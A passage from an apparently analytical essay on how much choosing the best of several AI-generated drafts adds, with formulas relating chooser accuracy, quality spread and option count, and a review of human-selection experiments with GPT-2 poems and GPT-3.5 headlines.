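Here μ is the average quality of the options. As before, ρ measures how well the chooser judges them, σ measures how much they differ in true quality, and E_k depends only on how many there are. Choosing adds only ρ·σ·E_k, because μ comes from the generator and a random pick would also get it on average.

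Suppose a model's drafts average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the chooser's ratings correlate with draft quality at ρ = 0.7. Choosing among four drafts adds 3.6 points on average, for an expected score of 73.6. A single draft from a model that averages 74 would score higher on average. Comparing the chosen draft with what the person would have written alone is a misleading measure of the gain from choosing, because the difference includes the model's entire advantage over the person.

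### Number, judgement and spread

The table shows the gain in units of σ for choosers of different ability.

| Options k | Perfect chooser | Added by the last doubling | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
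| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 1.66 | 1.17 | 0.72 |

A better chooser can get the same gain from far fewer options. A chooser with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88σ from 16 options, about what a perfect chooser gains from three (0.85σ). With four options, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.71 adds slightly more than doubling the options to eight, and leaves fewer to read.

A smaller spread σ reduces the gain in two ways. If the four drafts are nearly identical, the best one is barely better than the rest. They are also harder to tell apart, which lowers ρ. If the chooser's impressions have independent noise with standard deviation τ, ρ is σ/√(σ² + τ²) and the gain is E_k·σ²/√(σ² + τ²). Starting from σ = τ, halving σ lowers ρ from 0.71 to 0.45 and the gain by 68%.

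Asking for more varied drafts can therefore be worthwhile even if the drafts are worse on average. With four options and σ = τ, increasing the spread σ by half raises the gain by 0.56 times the original σ, so the pick improves as long as average quality falls by less than that.

### Estimating ρ from pairwise accuracy

Few people know their own ρ, but it is fairly easy to measure how often someone picks the better of two options. If a is that share over random pairs, the arcsine formula used for the summary experiments, solved for ρ, gives:

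ρ = sin(π·(a − 1/2))

To derive this, let X be the difference in true quality between two random options and Z the difference in the chooser's impressions, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Then Z = ρ·X + √(1 − ρ²)·Y, where Y is a standard normal variable independent of X. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The chooser is wrong when X and Z have opposite signs, which happens when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. These wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Solving for ρ gives the formula.

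An accuracy of 60% on pairs corresponds to ρ = 0.31, 67% to 0.5, 75% to 0.71 and 90% to 0.95. A chooser that is right on 75% of pairs therefore gets 71% of the gain that a perfect chooser would get.

The pairs have to be answers to the same prompt from the same model, like the options in the actual choice. Pairs from different sources are often easier to judge. In the summary experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers comparing two samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning, to about 85%, for the most proficient labelers comparing a model's sample with a human-written summary. Treating these figures as accuracies would give ρ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.89.

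The formula also fails if errors are concentrated among the options that look best. For example, the rare-flaw selector's pairwise accuracy of 99.8% converts to a ρ of almost exactly 1.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires knowing which option is truly better. For most writing, nobody knows this, so researchers usually report how often two judges agree. For summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed 66.9% of the time. Treating that as accuracy would give ρ = 0.51, which is probably too low.

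Two labelers disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so the errors of both reduce their agreement. If those errors are independent, 0.51 is the correlation between the two labelers, and ρ is its square root, 0.71, as in the estimates for the Reddit summaries. Each labeler would order about 75% of pairs as the shared view does. With four options, the gain is 0.73σ, not the 0.52σ that results from mistakenly using 0.51 as ρ.

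Shared errors raise agreement between judges. Two people who always choose the longer summary agree every time, even if length has little to do with quality. Discussion can also raise agreement without making the judges more accurate. The researchers in the summary project agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, and about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Some of that increase may reflect better judgement, but they were no longer judging independently.

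Agreement between judges therefore gives a reliable estimate of ρ only if their errors are independent. Even then, the estimate measures correlation with what the judges have in common, which may differ from what the reader needs.

Averaging several people's judgements cancels some of their independent errors, as it does for an ensemble of reward models. If three people each have ρ = 0.71 and independent errors, their average judgement has ρ = 0.87. Using that average to choose among four options gives a gain of 0.89σ.

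One person could instead use the same 12 readings to choose among 12 options, for a gain of 1.16σ. Under these assumptions, adding options helps more than adding judges unless each judge's ρ is below about 0.32 (60% accuracy), in which case three people choosing among four options do better than one person choosing among 12.

### Choices worth much more, and choices that do harm

The table of gains assumes normally distributed quality, but a choice can add far more when good options are rare and easy to recognise. For example, someone who has forgotten a name may recognise it at once in a list. Suppose each option has a 1% chance of being right and the chooser always recognises a right one.

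| Options k | Chance of ending up with a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 32 | 27% |
| 64 | 47% |

In this range, doubling the options nearly doubles the chance of success, whereas when quality is normally distributed, each doubling adds less than the one before. At k = 64 the gain is 4.7 standard deviations, twice the gain under a normal distribution. Most of this gain depends on reliably telling right options from wrong ones. A chooser who also accepts a tenth of the wrong options, like the unreliable checker described earlier, succeeds only 9% of the time.

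A chooser with no ability (ρ = 0) only wastes time, because its pick is as good as a random one. Choosing does harm only if the chooser tends to prefer worse options. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are plain and correct, and the other 20% are polished and wrong. If the chooser takes a polished answer whenever there is one, its pick is correct only when all k answers are plain. The chance of that falls from 80% with one answer to 41% with four and 3% with 16, even though the model hasn't changed.

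### Experiments in which people choose

To measure how much a human choice adds, an independent judge has to compare the chosen output with a random one from the same pool. The second study in Köbis and Mossink's *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020) came close to this design. The two researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first two lines of poems by professional poets, and it produced several continuations of each. They agreed on the best continuation in one condition and drew one at random from the same outputs in the other.

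In an online experiment, 384 participants each compared ten GPT-2 poems with the human originals and picked the poem they liked more in each pair. Random GPT-2 poems won 33.1% of the time and selected ones won 37.7%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005).

That is a gain of 0.20 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, which implies a selected poem would beat a random one about 55% of the time. For comparison, choosing among 64 answers with WebGPT's reward model gained 0.75 points. The poetry result can't be converted into ρ, because the paper doesn't report how many outputs the researchers chose from, and nobody scored the rejected poems to measure the spread. A gain of 0.20 points could come from good judges choosing among similar poems or from poor judges choosing among very different ones. With only two choosers and ten pairs of poems, luck in the random draws may also account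 for part of the difference.

The researchers tried to pick the best GPT-2 poems, but their selection seems to have increased the poems' resemblance to human writing more than their appeal to readers. A separate group of 185 participants could earn €0.50 for identifying the human poem. They were right 65.5% of the time when the GPT-2 poem was chosen at random. When the researchers had selected it, accuracy was 53.7%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

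In Köbis and Mossink's first study, GPT-2 poems that the researchers selected won 43% of comparisons with poems by untrained writers. The study didn't include a random draw from the same outputs, so the 43% reflects both GPT-2's average quality and the benefit of selecting among its poems.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes the quality differences between the selected and random GPT-2 poems as small. It also cites an experiment in which readers rated AI-generated haiku with human intervention as more beautiful than both human haiku and AI haiku without intervention. Intervention can include more than choosing, so these ratings alone don't show how much choosing adds.

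*Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with news headlines that suggests the opposite. Forty freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing each produced headlines for 20 articles, in four groups of ten. The first group wrote their own headlines, and the second chose the most appropriate of three written by GPT-3.5. The third group chose keywords for GPT-3.5 to emphasise before picking one of three headlines, and the fourth did the same but could also edit their pick. Twenty experienced evaluators then ranked six headlines per article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

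| Source of the headline | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original published headline | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.2 |
| Keywords, then a choice among three | 3.4 |
| Keywords, a choice among three, then editing | 3.4 |
| A choice among three | 3.7 |
| Written by the participant | 3.8 |

The headlines that people picked from three ranked worse than the headlines from GPT-3.5 alone. Based on the published counts of each rank, a picked headline would beat a random GPT-only headline in about 41% of pairings, counting ties as half. A perfect choice from three headlines of the same average quality would win 75% of pairings, and a random choice would win 50%.

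This could mean that the participants' choices lowered headline quality, but the design doesn't establish it, because evaluators saw one GPT-only headline per article and did not rank the headlines that participants had rejected. Participants also seem to have received different lists, since only 11 of the 840 headlines in the study duplicated another. The 20 GPT-only headlines may have been better than the average option, by luck or because of how the model was prompted. Participants and evaluators may also have used different criteria, since participants picked the most appropriate headline, while evaluators had a checklist of taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth.

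If the evaluators had scored all three options, the researchers could have isolated the value of the choice by subtracting the options' average score from the score of the pick. That difference is ρ·σ·E_3, whatever the quality of the generator. The scores would also have given σ, and the researchers could then have calculated ρ from σ and the difference. None of these experiments measured ρ, σ and k together, so they don't test the formula's predictions for human choosers.

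### The cost of reading more options

A machine can easily score 64 answers, but a person has to put effort into reading each one. If that effort is equivalent to c in units of quality, another option is worth reading only while it adds more than c to the expected quality of the pick. For a chooser with ρ = 0.71, the second option adds 0.40σ, the third 0.20σ, the fourth 0.13σ and the fifth just under 0.10σ. The best number to read is therefore four when c = 0.1σ, and it rises to eight when c = 0.05σ. A chooser with ρ = 0.5 should stop at three when c = 0.1σ, because poorer judgement makes each additional option less valuable.

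For short texts, the measured delays are small. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024), looking at a suggested continuation delayed a user's next keystroke by about 21 milliseconds on average. The delay did not grow significantly with the suggestion's length, but it depended on whether the suggestion was correct.

Selecting a phrase from a list takes longer, an average of 4.3 seconds for people writing emails in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021). They accepted a suggestion from 455 of the 3,042 lists they opened, about 15%, so the time per accepted phrase should also include the time spent on lists they rejected. Asked how many suggestions they wanted, participants gave a median answer of three after the first part of the study and four after the second. Those answers are close to the best number for a reading penalty of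 0.1σ, but they are also close to the study's default setting, which may have influenced them.

People seem to like having a choice. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), participants rated a single suggestion worse than a list of three. Writing with three suggestions took longer than writing with none, but writing time did not differ significantly among the four interfaces that offered suggestions. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that reading three suggestions takes longer than reading one.

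Choosing takes a person much longer when the options are long. Ding and colleagues estimated from a pilot that evaluating an article with six headlines takes about three minutes. At the pace of WebGPT's labelers, about five minutes per answer, reading 64 long answers would take more than five hours, which few questions justify. A person can realistically choose among only a few long answers unless a machine selector narrows the field first.

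### One large choice or several small ones

A chooser can also pick one of four options, ask the model for four new versions of it, and repeat. If the new versions are on average as good as the option they came from and have the same spread σ, a perfect chooser adds 1.03σ per round. Three rounds then add 3.09σ and require reading 12 options, whereas one choice among 64 adds 2.34σ.

The advantage of selecting over several rounds depends entirely on the assumption about the spread in quality. Each best-of-4 round adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, so three rounds add at most 1.91. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the square-root ceiling on the gain at 1.91 nats is 1.95σ. Three rounds can add 3.09σ only if the longer process would produce a wider range of quality even without selection. Under this assumption it does, because three rounds of random picks would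 give a final standard deviation of √3·σ, or 1.73σ. Choosing once among 64 finished results of that longer process would add 4.06σ.

The result is different when the rounds divide a fixed amount of variation. Suppose an article has three paragraphs whose qualities vary independently and contribute equally to the article's total spread σ. Each paragraph then has a spread of σ/√3, and choosing the best of four versions of each adds 3 × 1.03σ/√3, or 1.78σ.

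| Procedure | Reading, in whole answers | Gain with a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 4 | 4 | 1.03σ |
| Three paragraphs, each chosen from 4 versions | 4 | 1.78σ |
| One choice among 64 | 64 | 2.34σ |
| Three rounds of 4, each with spread σ | 12 | 3.09σ |

Choosing the best of four versions of each paragraph in a three-paragraph article gains less than choosing the best of 64 whole articles, but it takes only a sixteenth as much reading. The versions can be combined into 64 different articles, and choosing the best version of each paragraph finds the best of these. The gain is smaller because the 64 combinations share paragraphs, so they differ less from one another than 64 independent articles would. Choosing by paragraph also assumes that the best paragraphs fit together, which is doubtful for an argument or a story.

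In practice, revisions of one draft probably differ less than fresh drafts do. If the spread in each round is 74% of the spread in the round before, three rounds of four add about as much as one choice among 64. If the spread halves each time, they add only 1.80σ. With an imperfect chooser, the spread must shrink less for the three rounds to match the single choice, because ρ falls as the spread does. If ρ starts at 0.71 and the chooser's noise stays the same, the spread in each round must be about 82% of the spread in the round before.

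Stiennon and colleagues' summary experiments contain indirect evidence that improved answers are harder to tell apart. Labelers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries, but on 60.4% of pairs from a model of the same size trained further by reinforcement learning. If the labelers' judgements were equally noisy in both cases, reinforcement learning reduced the spread in summary quality to about 55% of what it had been, and one choice added about 40% as much. The 60.4% rate has a standard error of 5.9 points, and a rate one standard error higher would put the spread at 79%. Reinforcement learning also changes a model more than a few rounds of revision would change a draft.

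A chooser can also make the same mistake in every round, whereas the calculation assumes that errors are independent between rounds. For example, someone who overrates long answers may pick the longest version each time, so each new set of versions starts from a longer text.

In the headline experiment, choosing keywords before choosing a headline was a form of two-stage selection. It improved the average rank from 3.7 to 3.4, and the resulting headlines ranked better than those from a single choice among three in about 55% of pairings. No group worked with randomly chosen keywords, so the improvement may come from people choosing the right keywords, or GPT-3.5 may write better headlines when it has keywords to follow.
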